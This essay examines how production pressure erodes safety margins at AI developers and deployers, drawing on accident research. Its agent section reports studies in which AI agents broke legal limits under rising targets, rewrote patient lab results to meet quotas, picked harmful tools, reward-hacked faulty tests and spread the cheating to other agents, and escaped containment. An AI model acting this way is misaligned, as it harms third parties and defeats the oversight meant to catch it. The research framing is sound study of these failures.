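# Production pressure and the erosion of safety margins in organisations that build and deploy AI

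## What production pressure and safety margins are in an AI organisation

Production pressure means demands for output, speed or lower cost that compete with safety work for time, money and attention. Accident researchers use the term in spaceflight, energy, transport and medicine. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in 2003, the investigation board found that NASA had failed to balance safety risks against intense production pressure. In *How to design a safety organization*, David Woods (2012) describes how people working hard to meet near-term targets drop safety tasks, which shrinks safety margins in a way that is very hard to see from inside the organisation until something fails.

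In artificial intelligence (AI), production pressure affects both developers, the companies that train models, and deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own work or sell a service built on one. An engineer at a developer may get one week to test a model when she wanted three. A clerk at an insurer may have two minutes to check a letter a model drafted.

A safety margin is the distance between how people are running a system and the point at which harm becomes likely. The boundary is the limit beyond which running the system is no longer acceptably safe, and people often don't know exactly where it is. Slack is time, staff or money that isn't committed to current production and so is available for checking and recovery.

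Definitions of production pressure differ on whether it is always present. CER's *Safety Culture Threat*, a briefing from Canada's energy regulator, treats it as an imbalance that arises when, for instance, leaders overvalue output. Woods holds that organisations are always under production pressure, to varying degrees. His definition is more useful because it leaves open how well an organisation has coped, so a company can be under heavy pressure and still have wide safety margins.

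A routine hospital case illustrates production pressure and safety margins. Pascale Carayon (2007), in *Production Pressures*, describes a 65-year-old man who came in for electroconvulsive therapy, which takes less than ten minutes and which he had undergone dozens of times. The anaesthetist for the session had called in sick. The service had no plan for unexpected absences and rarely cancelled a case, so it asked a second anaesthetist, who was already overseeing three operations. He protested, then agreed. In his hurry he took the wrong vial from the refrigerator and gave a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended. The patient did not wake on time, and staff supported his breathing for about half an hour before they reversed the drug. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

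The pressure came from a waiting patient and a habit of not cancelling, and Carayon thinks some of it probably came from the doctor's own sympathy for the man. There was no slack, because no colleague was free to step in. The margin was the anaesthetist's attention, which was already divided among three operations, and nobody could have said beforehand whether a fourth patient would take him over the boundary. He had never made this mistake before. Carayon concedes that causation is hard to prove in such a case, but the situation is common enough. In a survey of anaesthesiologists that she cites, 49% had seen a colleague pressed to work in a way they considered unsafe.

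### From training to use, and the margin at each step

A model goes through a series of steps before it reaches users, and each step has its own safety margin. Some margins are measured in days, others in points on a test or minutes of a reviewer's time.

A model is first trained, meaning that its developer adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. Part of training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Models in RL can run code and use tools, so they can cause harm long before there is a product. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised an outside company's live systems. The safety margin at this stage consists of the barriers around the model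 and the time it takes to stop it.

Some figures exist for that time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert after monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. If both periods are used up, about an hour passes, which is a long time for software. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described faster stops. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, work halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

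Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Its plainest margin is the number of days available. Another is the gap between the capability a test measures and a threshold the developer set in advance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the level of hacking skill the company labels Critical. By 1 September, with more evidence, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack through them, against many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. Settling this question about one capability had taken 25 days, so a developer with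 ten days until launch would have had to decide without the answer.

A safety framework matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model. The framework is a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards, and the safeguards must be in place before the developer proceeds. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the original version defined levels of capability, attached required protections to each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy substantially. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capabilities. Such documents have also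 become a basis for law in California, New York and the European Union.

At the moment of release, a framework protects the possibility of deciding "not yet". Barkett and colleagues object that companies write the policies meant to constrain their own releases, run the tests and enforce the results. OpenAI partly addressed this objection in November 2026, when it began admitting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring on site, under the arrangements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside assessment adds to the safety margin at release only if a bad finding can delay the release.

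Staged access means releasing a model to a few users before releasing it to many. OpenAI moves from research to use by its own staff, then to use by the public. The safety margin is the ability to withdraw the model. A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Withdrawal also gets harder with use, because a deployer that has, for example, rebuilt its claims department around a model will resist losing it.

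Monitoring continues throughout, and the relevant margin is the number of independent safeguards. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. OpenAI lists three safeguards: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment work to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. It estimates that monitoring uses an amount of computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. These safeguards may not stay independent, because OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. If a defending model shares a blind spot with the model it guards against, two safeguards may protect little better than one.

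The deployer connects the model to records, software and permissions. A model that passed every test can still do damage once it is connected. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety belongs to the whole system of people, software and incentives, and that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They cite a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The deployer's safety margin consists of whatever can prevent or limit harm from a bad output, such as permissions withheld from the model, actions that can be undone, and a manual procedure that still works.

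Human review is usually the last of these, and its margin is reviewer time. Suppose one person has eight hours a day to check 60 draft letters, or eight minutes each. If the model lets the firm send 240 letters a day and the firm hires no more reviewers, that falls to two minutes each, even though the organisation chart still includes a reviewer.

### Where the pressure comes from

Rivalry between developers is the best documented source of production pressure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses competition in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and says that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its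 competitive position. The claim is plausible, though a company has reasons to describe its own restraint as a sacrifice.

National competition adds to this pressure. Barkett and colleagues describe a strategic rivalry between the United States and China in which AI capability has become a matter of national security and economic survival. They judge that the combined pressure has few precedents outside wartime. They argue from history and published commentary, and did not measure how much testing time any company has lost because of the rivalry.

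Internal targets affect the people doing the work more directly. In August 2026 OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller ones, and the company wrote of great cost and delays to its research. Each week of checking counted as a week's delay against a plan. The Canadian regulator lists warning signs in such settings: deadlines based on optimistic assumptions, frequent overruns, rewards that favour output, and leaders who become less strict about procedure when work falls behind.

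The clearer illustrations of pressure from customers and investors come from older industries. Boeing chose to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft partly because certification as a variant would spare airlines expensive simulator training. Barkett and colleagues trace the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 back to that choice. The airlines wanted a cheaper changeover, and the engineering followed from that, though no customer had asked for less safety. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) repeats a marine safety official's worry, after a Scandinavian ferry disaster, that banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, were increasingly running ships. The ferry example is an anecdote, and neither case shows a measured effect on AI companies.

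### Thin, shrinking and unknown margins

Critics and defenders of AI companies often talk past each other because "the margin is too small" can mean several things.

A thin margin, meaning a short distance to the boundary at a given moment, is not necessarily alarming. Rasmussen thought that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding a wide margin that then decays unpredictably under pressure. The danger depends largely on how far conditions can suddenly change. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe an American hospital whose wards and intensive care unit had been full for weeks. One day a surgical patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, whose occupant was waiting for a ward bed, whose occupant was well enough to go home and was waiting for a relative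 to collect him. When a hospital has no empty beds, a late lift home can stop surgery. Spare capacity with no obvious assigned use is also the first thing to go. The workshop outline *Making room for slack* warns that managers are likely to see a standing buffer as waste and absorb it into other projects.

It takes at least two measurements, made at different times, to show that a safety margin is shrinking. A developer that cuts testing from twelve weeks to eight has a shrinking margin, at least in days, though it may not be less safe, since the tests may have improved. Another developer that has always tested for three weeks has a thin but steady margin. Comparing the two only once would wrongly suggest that the second developer's margin is the one shrinking. Researchers call it drift when a margin shrinks gradually through many small changes that each make sense locally.

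The size of some margins is unknown. Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, OpenAI could not have stated how far Astra was from the Critical threshold. The margin might have been comfortable or already gone. The company acted as if it were gone and required its strictest security for all work involving the model, which is a reasonable but burdensome way to treat an unknown margin. Cook and Rasmussen argue that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the boundary lies. If so, a year without an accident is weak evidence about the margin, which could be thin, shrinking or wide.

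### What the research studies, and why AI is not a factory

Resilience engineering studies how organisations keep operating safely as conditions change, and how they become brittle without noticing. For Woods, the practical questions are whether an organisation can detect that its margins are eroding and whether it can revise its own picture of the risks it runs. Workplace safety research is older and more statistical, and examines how workload, supervision, incentives and rules affect injuries and errors. The two fields overlap heavily on production pressure. *Production pressure and its relationship to safety* (Hashemian and Triantis, 2023) is a systematic review of the studies on it.

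Both fields developed around hazards that mostly stay the same. A stamping press is as dangerous one week as the next, and after some years of injury records its owner knows roughly how often it hurts someone. A new AI model can introduce a hazard that its predecessor did not have. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and safeguards that were adequate for earlier models were not enough for it. The boundary is also poorly measured. A company sets the thresholds in its safety framework hoping that harm lies beyond them, and a test finds only the abilities that the testers manage to bring out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It also acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability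 brings new complexity.

Kroll and colleagues think people in AI too often assume that the technology is alien and that safety must start again from nothing, when the preconditions of disaster are familiar: permanent rush, bad incentives and a culture that discourages bad news. Technology also outpaced its rules before AI. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate rules, which was too long for the industries of that time. Kroll and colleagues are probably right about the organisations themselves, since existing theories can explain why a tired team skips a check. Methods of measuring safety are harder to transfer from other industries. A factory can compare this year's injuries with last year's on the same machines, while a developer that replaces its model within months has no such series.

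## The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness

Checking work takes time that could go into output. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who works on industrial safety, generalised this into the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle. In his lecture slides, *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) states that people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against the time, effort and materials they spend doing it. Preparing includes recognising the situation, choosing a plan and checking that the conditions for it hold. He concludes that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and that no activity can be expected to succeed without a minimum of both.

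He gives no formula, but the principle works like a time budget. If a team has T hours, and spends p of them on preparing and checking and d on producing, then p + d ≤ T. Once every hour is in use, another hour of production leaves one hour less for checking. Preparing and producing also each need a minimum number of hours, and a team whose T is smaller than the sum of the two minimums will fail however it divides the day. The trade-off holds only while T stays fixed and an hour of checking achieves as much as it did before. A team with idle hours, or with a new tool that halves the time a check takes, can become faster and more thorough at once. So the principle is weaker than the common reading that every gain in safety reduces output.

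### Why cutting corners usually makes sense

Hollnagel regards these trade-offs as normal and necessary, and never wrong in themselves. One of his examples comes from a 1931 textbook on accident prevention. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick his instructions required. He had worked that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, and had never been hurt. If using the stick took three seconds longer per cut, he had saved about an hour and a quarter in total. All his experience suggested that the short method was quicker and harmless, and nothing in those earlier cuts could have shown him that it was dangerous.

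Most shortcuts turn out better than that one. Hollnagel timed a radio call to an aircraft approaching Frankfurt. The standard wording took about 4.7 seconds, and the clipped version that controllers used took about 3.0. At busy times Frankfurt has more than 50 arrivals an hour with about 14 transmissions each, or about 700 transmissions an hour. If every call took 4.7 seconds, controllers would be talking for almost 55 minutes of each hour, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back. At 3.0 seconds the total is 35 minutes. Extrapolating from a single phrase is rough, but the controllers plainly could not handle that traffic using the standard wording.

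For the same reason, working strictly to rule is a form of industrial action. Staff follow every instruction exactly, so nobody can discipline them, and production slows or stops. Surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies, according to a count Hollnagel cites. The people who write such rules usually add them one at a time, and nobody has to work out how long it takes to follow them all. Hollnagel thinks that if everyone tried to be thorough, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve, but that it would be reckless to let everyone be efficient.

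His compromise is to insist on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another, if those handovers are known to be critical to both safety and production. The rules of thumb he lists help explain why. People skip a check because they expect someone else to do it later or believe someone else already has. Either belief is reasonable by itself, but at a handover the sender may assume that the receiver will check while the receiver assumes that the sender has, so nobody does.

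An aircraft pushback at an airport went wrong in a similar way. Ground crews push back aircraft for many airlines, each with its own procedure, and they often use a general one that fits none of them exactly. In this case, the tug driver received a thumbs-up and applied power while the pilots were still waiting for the ground crew to tell them to release the parking brakes. The driver felt resistance, applied more power, and the nose landing gear collapsed. In AI, the comparable handovers are from the staff who train a model to the staff who test it, and from developer to deployer.

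### Acute and chronic goals

The budget shows that some work must be cut, but not which work. Woods explains that it is usually safety work because organisations get quick feedback on acute goals, such as meeting a launch date, but slow feedback or none on chronic goals, such as safety.

A manager who is a week behind can miss the deadline, which everyone will notice that day, or drop a week of tests, which will most likely cause no harm. If something does go wrong a year later, someone else may bear the consequences, and investigators may never connect the failure to those tests. The immediate benefit of meeting the deadline can therefore sway her even if she cares about safety as much as her colleagues do.

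Woods concludes that investments in safety matter most when an organisation has the least to spare for them, because rising pressure is what upsets the balance. Safety staff who object at such a moment pour "cold water" on the work, as he puts it, and they often have no practical help to offer the managers they have just stopped. They get a better hearing after an accident, but the memory fades and production slowly comes to dominate again, which is a case of drift. Woods says this happened at NASA before the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and again before *Columbia*.

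Woods reasons largely from organisations that had accidents, so his cases can't show how often safety work holds up under pressure. Safety also doesn't have to remain a chronic, or long-term, goal. Staff can miss OpenAI's 30-minute target for raising alerts today, so that small part of safety work has an immediate deadline, more like a launch date.

### Ten reviewers and a lost half hour

Suppose a software company has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking proposed changes to its code. At 60 changes a day, each change gets an hour of review. Then an AI coding assistant doubles the number of changes to 120, a rise that field studies of AI-written code make plausible, and each change gets 30 minutes. The rules stay the same, and every change still gets the reviewer's approval it needs.

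The lost half hour may not matter if the additional changes are small or if reviewers used to spend much of the hour arguing about style. But they may now be reading the code without running it, and the approval records would look the same either way.

In a hypothetical example, one change in twenty contains a serious defect, and reviewers catch 90% of these defects when they spend an hour on each change but only 80% when they spend half an hour. At 60 changes a day and an hour per review, three changes contain serious defects and an average of 0.3 get through. At 120 changes a day and half an hour per review, six contain serious defects and 1.2 get through, which is four times as many. The higher volume alone would double the number of missed defects, and the ten-point fall in the catch rate doubles it again.

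Managers who wait for incidents will be slow to find this out. If one escaped defect in fifty causes an incident, the company goes from one incident every 167 working days, on average, to one every 42. The chance of getting through a month of 20 working days without an incident falls from about 89% to about 62%, so managers can learn very little from a single month without one.

They could get better evidence by planting known defects and counting how many the reviewers catch at each pace. Fifty at each pace would not be enough, since the expected catches are 45 and 40 and chance could easily produce that gap. Two hundred at each would probably be enough. If the defects are planted in dummy changes, those 400 reviews take 300 hours, or five days of the whole team's time. A less time-consuming method is to pick a few approved changes at random each week and give them a second, hour-long review.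 Both methods take time from the same 60 hours a day. Finding out whether the margin has shrunk is itself a chronic task, and a team under pressure is likely to put it off.

### Does the principle explain too much?

ETTO explains the severed thumb and the radio calls equally well, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Once the outcome is known, people can be called too efficient if a shortcut ended in an accident, well balanced if it didn't, and too thorough if the product shipped late. Hollnagel's 2009 book *The ETTO Principle* invites this complaint by holding that failures and successes arise from the same processes, because identifying such a process doesn't predict which shift will end badly. Hollnagel observes that people demand thoroughness once hindsight has shown that efficiency was the wrong choice.

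The principle is easier to test as a claim about how people spend their time. It implies that when output rises and neither staff nor tools change, minutes of checking per item will fall, which anyone can check against timesheets. Woods's distinction implies that the steps whose benefits come late will be cut first. A company that met a hard deadline by cutting features and kept its full test period would be a counterexample, and if most companies did this, the account would be wrong. Neither idea predicts how much harm the lost checking does, so a company needs something like the planted defects to measure it.

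Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 40 years in the field, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel misdescribes safety engineering. He contrasts Safety-I, which tries to reduce the number of things that go wrong, with Safety-II, which studies how work usually goes right. Leveson calls his Safety-I a straw man. She writes that engineers do not believe designers can foresee everything, and that they keep human operators in systems because people can adapt. She also accuses him of conflating workplace safety with the safety of engineered products, two fields with separate histories and methods.

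Hollnagel wrote that safety competes with productivity under Safety-I because Safety-I focuses on preventing bad outcomes. Leveson replies that this does not follow, and that preventing accidents usually raises productivity, since accidents are very costly and operators who need not worry about causing a tragedy can concentrate on efficiency. She has found a real weakness. In his lecture, Hollnagel has safety and core business competing for resources under Safety-I and helping each other under Safety-II. But if people practically always face the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, it can't disappear just because the safety office has started to study successes.

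Her criticism applies less to ETTO itself. She worked from Hollnagel's 2014 and 2018 books and did not discuss his earlier one on the trade-off. She accepts that safety and productivity can conflict in the short term, and when discussing how much protection to build into a system, she writes, "There are always tradeoffs." Hollnagel says that efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present. Both therefore accept that checking can reduce output in the short term, which is when a launch date falls, and increase it later.

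They differ more over the remedy. Leveson wants designers to remove the conflict, or at least reduce it, so that safety does not depend on an operator's good judgement each time. She gives the example of interlocks, which keep a machine from restarting until maintenance is complete. A guard over the saw blade would have protected the operator's thumb better than another reminder about the stick. For the ten reviewers, the equivalent might be software that releases each change to a few users first and withdraws it when errors rise, so that a missed defect does less harm. But building that software takes time that managers could have given to features, so the trade-off reappears in the design budget, where it may be easier to see.

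### AI agents under pressure

Hollnagel thought that only people and their organisations make the trade-off. He wrote that machines cannot make it unless they are designed or programmed to, and that they then follow an algorithm rather than the flexible judgement people use. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, are a good test of this claim because engineers do not normally give them a rule for when to skip a check. If agents still give up safeguards as demands on them rise, the claim needs at least a small qualification.

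*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) describes the most literal experiment, in which coding agents had to write software tests within time limits ranging from 60 to 600 seconds. At 60 seconds, the average score for whether the tests ran at all was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python, and scores rose sharply with more time. Many failures occurred because agents had no time to finish the cycle of writing, checking and repairing. This supports Hollnagel's claim about a minimum, but it is poor evidence of a trade-off because the time limit cut the agents off, and the experiment does not establish that they chose to check less.

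*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models over 30 rounds of simulated economic decisions, with memory carried from round to round. In one task, the agent managed investments under a legal limit on risky holdings. The experimenters raised its target every ten rounds, while a control group kept the original target. No agent in the control group broke the limit. In the other group, all eight models complied for the first ten rounds. Once the target exceeded what lawful trades could deliver, violations rose to an average of 87.5% of trades, and they averaged 84.0% in the last ten rounds. Only the target differed between the groups, so raising it caused the violations.

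In a second task, agents set wages. In the last ten rounds, the cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in 46.7% to 100% of their decisions in that period. The other three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5, never did. In a third task, which involved pricing on a digital platform, the rising target made no difference to seven of the eight models. A model's conduct in one task did not reliably predict its conduct in another, as GPT-5.4 kept to the minimum wage in every decision but broke the investment limit in every trade of the last twenty rounds.

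Ling and colleagues also tested the models on single decisions. All eight refused when a user explicitly asked for a trade above the investment limit, but two of them broke the limit 92% and 94% of the time when they had a return target and nobody had suggested breaking a rule.

These experiments used targets that no honest agent could meet, which is harsher than the usual deadline. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes similar experiments that used urgency and shortages. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against flying. After finding that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception". Without the cues about urgency, it declined when it met the same obstacle. Across several kinds of task, the share of rules that GPT-4o kept fell from 0.711 under low pressure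 to 0.545 under high pressure, while its success at the task rose from 0.609 to 0.690, which looks like a trade of safety for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept fewer rules under high pressure, with its share falling from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success fell too. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first did not help. The models are old by now, and the pressure consisted only of words.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, put agents under six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time and money, at increasing strength. In each of its 5,874 tasks, an agent could use a safe tool, which always returned an error, or a harmful one that it had been warned against. All the models highlighted in the paper chose the harmful tool more often under strong pressure than under none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding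 name also raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's description still carried the warning.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios, each with a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, found only 30, and rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they qualified. The share of runs with serious misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Because every scenario had a target, the study cannot show how the models would have behaved without that pressure. Ordering agents to reach the target did not reliably lead to more misconduct than giving them an incentive to do so. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 17.5% under orders and 25.0% under incentives.

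Hollnagel's remark is still literally true, because training is a way of designing a machine. Its practical meaning has changed, though, because developers did not choose where these agents would break limits and found out only by testing them. The evidence is also incomplete. The experiments with targets counted broken limits but did not measure how much effort agents moved from checking to producing, which is the trade-off ETTO describes.

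### AI agents in teams

An agent may check too little for reasons other than pressure. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests with no added pressure. The agents completed 95% of requests given on their own and 51% of those in chains, because they declared a request done as soon as their own tests passed and then built on the mistakes those tests had missed. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. An agent that cannot recognise a defect isn't trading thoroughness for speed. The result also suggests that the company with ten reviewers could not simply use another agent to make up the half hours of review it lacks.

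Working in groups brings its own problems. *EAIR* (2026) studied teams of agents in companies under mild and strong pressure. Each agent could approve a payment to a customer of up to $20, under a shared cap of $40 a quarter. Teams broke the cap by making several individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The difference of five runs could well be chance. The high rate under mild pressure is more informative, because it shows that most of the problem was present before the pressure increased. Strong pressure raised the average payout from $62.83 to $71.96 without improving the teams' record on service targets.

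Two studies from November 2026 examined only teamwork, without varying deadlines or raising targets. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of accepted work, 94% of the agents who saw a colleague's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

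Rejecting cheats helped less than one would hope. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest colleague worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came with a cheat already marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures describe how cheating spreads more than how often it starts. When cheating started without a planted example, the trigger was a single sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence is close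 to a performance target, but it states what counts as success and adds no time pressure.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 a patient, but no solution could meet both. Since the single agent and the team faced the same conflict, any difference between them came from how the work was organised.

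When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Evidently, a more capable model did not keep a team from doing worse than a single agent, and a small gap on one task did not mean a small gap on the other.

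In the sepsis task, three differences in behaviour accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Agents in teams less often ran the finished system on real data, less often noticed that it was missing sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they noticed it. The same analysis explained much less of the gap in the news task. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because the others are there. It closely resembles Hollnagel's rule of thumb that someone else will check.

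The remedies fit his advice about handovers. Reviewing each coder's part did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider safety, and neither did a group chat. Each part could work properly while the assembled system sent sick people home. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the job. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. It did the same in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

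## How practice drifts toward the boundary

A single shortcut moves a few minutes from checking to production. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to explain how thousands of such shortcuts add up over years. He had read the court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the ferry at Zeebrugge and the reactor at Chernobyl. He concluded that each organisation had moved steadily toward its accident while trying to save money in a competitive market, and that the disasters were not coincidences of unrelated failures.

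### Three boundaries and two gradients

According to Rasmussen, instructions set a goal and rule out some methods but leave many ways of doing a job, and people settle on one by trying things out. His 1997 model places three boundaries around the possible ways of working. Work beyond the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organisation can afford. Staff can't keep up with work beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, and they can lose control of a hazardous process beyond the boundary of acceptable performance.

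Cook and Rasmussen represent the organisation's current way of working as a point inside this space, the operating point. Two gradients act on it. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure and toward efficiency. Workers discover an effort gradient as they find that some ways of doing a job are less tiring than others. Both tend to push work toward the boundary of acceptable performance, because checking costs money and takes effort.

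Local variation causes the rest of the movement. Someone is ill, a delivery comes late, or a tool breaks, and people do the job a little differently that day. Rasmussen compares these changes to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. The changes are random, but people tend to keep the ones that save money or effort, so the operating point drifts in that direction. If a software team loses a tester for a day and the release still goes well, the team may use the shorter schedule in its next plan. If a release takes a day longer, the team sees it only as late.

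The result is a gradual migration toward the boundary of acceptable performance, and an accident may follow if the organisation crosses that boundary and cannot get back. Rasmussen calls this migration very likely. His diagram has no units, so it shows the direction but not the speed.

### How 20 days of testing become 12

Suppose an AI developer tests each new model for 20 days, and at every release someone finds a reason to cut the testing period by 5% of its current length. The period falls to 19 days after one release, 15.5 after five and 12 after ten. Testing is then about 40% shorter than it was originally, although managers never approved a cut of more than one day at a time, and the tenth cut was only about five working hours.

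Suppose the team needs 14.5 days of testing to reliably find a dangerous behaviour. It starts with a margin of 5.5 days and crosses the boundary at the seventh release, when testing falls from 14.7 days to just under 14. That cut is smaller than any of the six before it, so the team can't tell from its size that testing is now too short.

When a limit on testing cuts takes effect depends on which schedule the team compares each new one with. A rule requiring special approval for cuts of more than 10% from the previous release would never apply. If the team measured cuts from the original 20 days instead, the rule would apply at the third release, when testing falls to 17.1 days.

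All of this assumes that the tests themselves don't improve from one release to the next.

### The ferry at Zeebrugge

The imaginary test team could see its whole schedule, but in a larger organisation several departments use the same safety margin and each sees only its own part. Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died.

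Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the vessel. The ship became less stable because equipment added by the shipyard made it heavier, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and it carried too many passengers. Other decisions affected how the crew docked and departed. The company had transferred the *Herald* from Calais to Zeebrugge, where a different berth required a new docking procedure. Operations managers added time pressure, and the crew came to rely on unsafe rules of thumb.

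Each department was trying to run its own part of the business cheaply. A ship with a healthy stability margin might cope with overweight lorries, but the same margin also had to absorb the extra equipment and passengers. Whoever managed passenger numbers had no reason to think about lorries. Rasmussen argues that the safe limit for one person's work depends on what people in other departments have already done, and that nobody can see the full combination during daily work, though investigators can easily draw it after the accident.

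He also thinks that if an extra safety measure had blocked the immediate cause, some other ordinary variation would very likely have set off an accident later. One shipwreck isn't enough evidence to confirm this. A light on the bridge showing whether the bow doors were shut would have prevented this kind of accident on every voyage, so a single fix can be very useful even in an organisation that is drifting.

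### Why nobody misses a lost layer

Defence in depth should help here, because one failed layer does not by itself cause harm. But Rasmussen noticed that if losing a layer has no visible effect, nobody is prompted to restore it, and the layers tend to decay under steady cost pressure.

Suppose a company has three independent checks, each of which misses one dangerous error in ten, and its staff make ten such errors a year. One error in 1,000 gets past all three checks, so the company can expect an accident about once a century. If it drops one check, one error in 100 gets through, and it can expect an accident about once a decade. Even then, it has roughly a 60% chance of going five years without an accident, so the managers who dropped the check will probably see none in that time and conclude that they were right to drop it.

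They would learn more by counting what each check catches, though this works better for some checks than for others. With all three in place, the first check catches nine errors a year, the second catches about one, and the third catches one every 11 years or so. If the first stops working, the second starts catching nine a year, and someone may ask why. If the third stops working, the counts look no different. Because it catches so little, the third would also look like the obvious check to cut.

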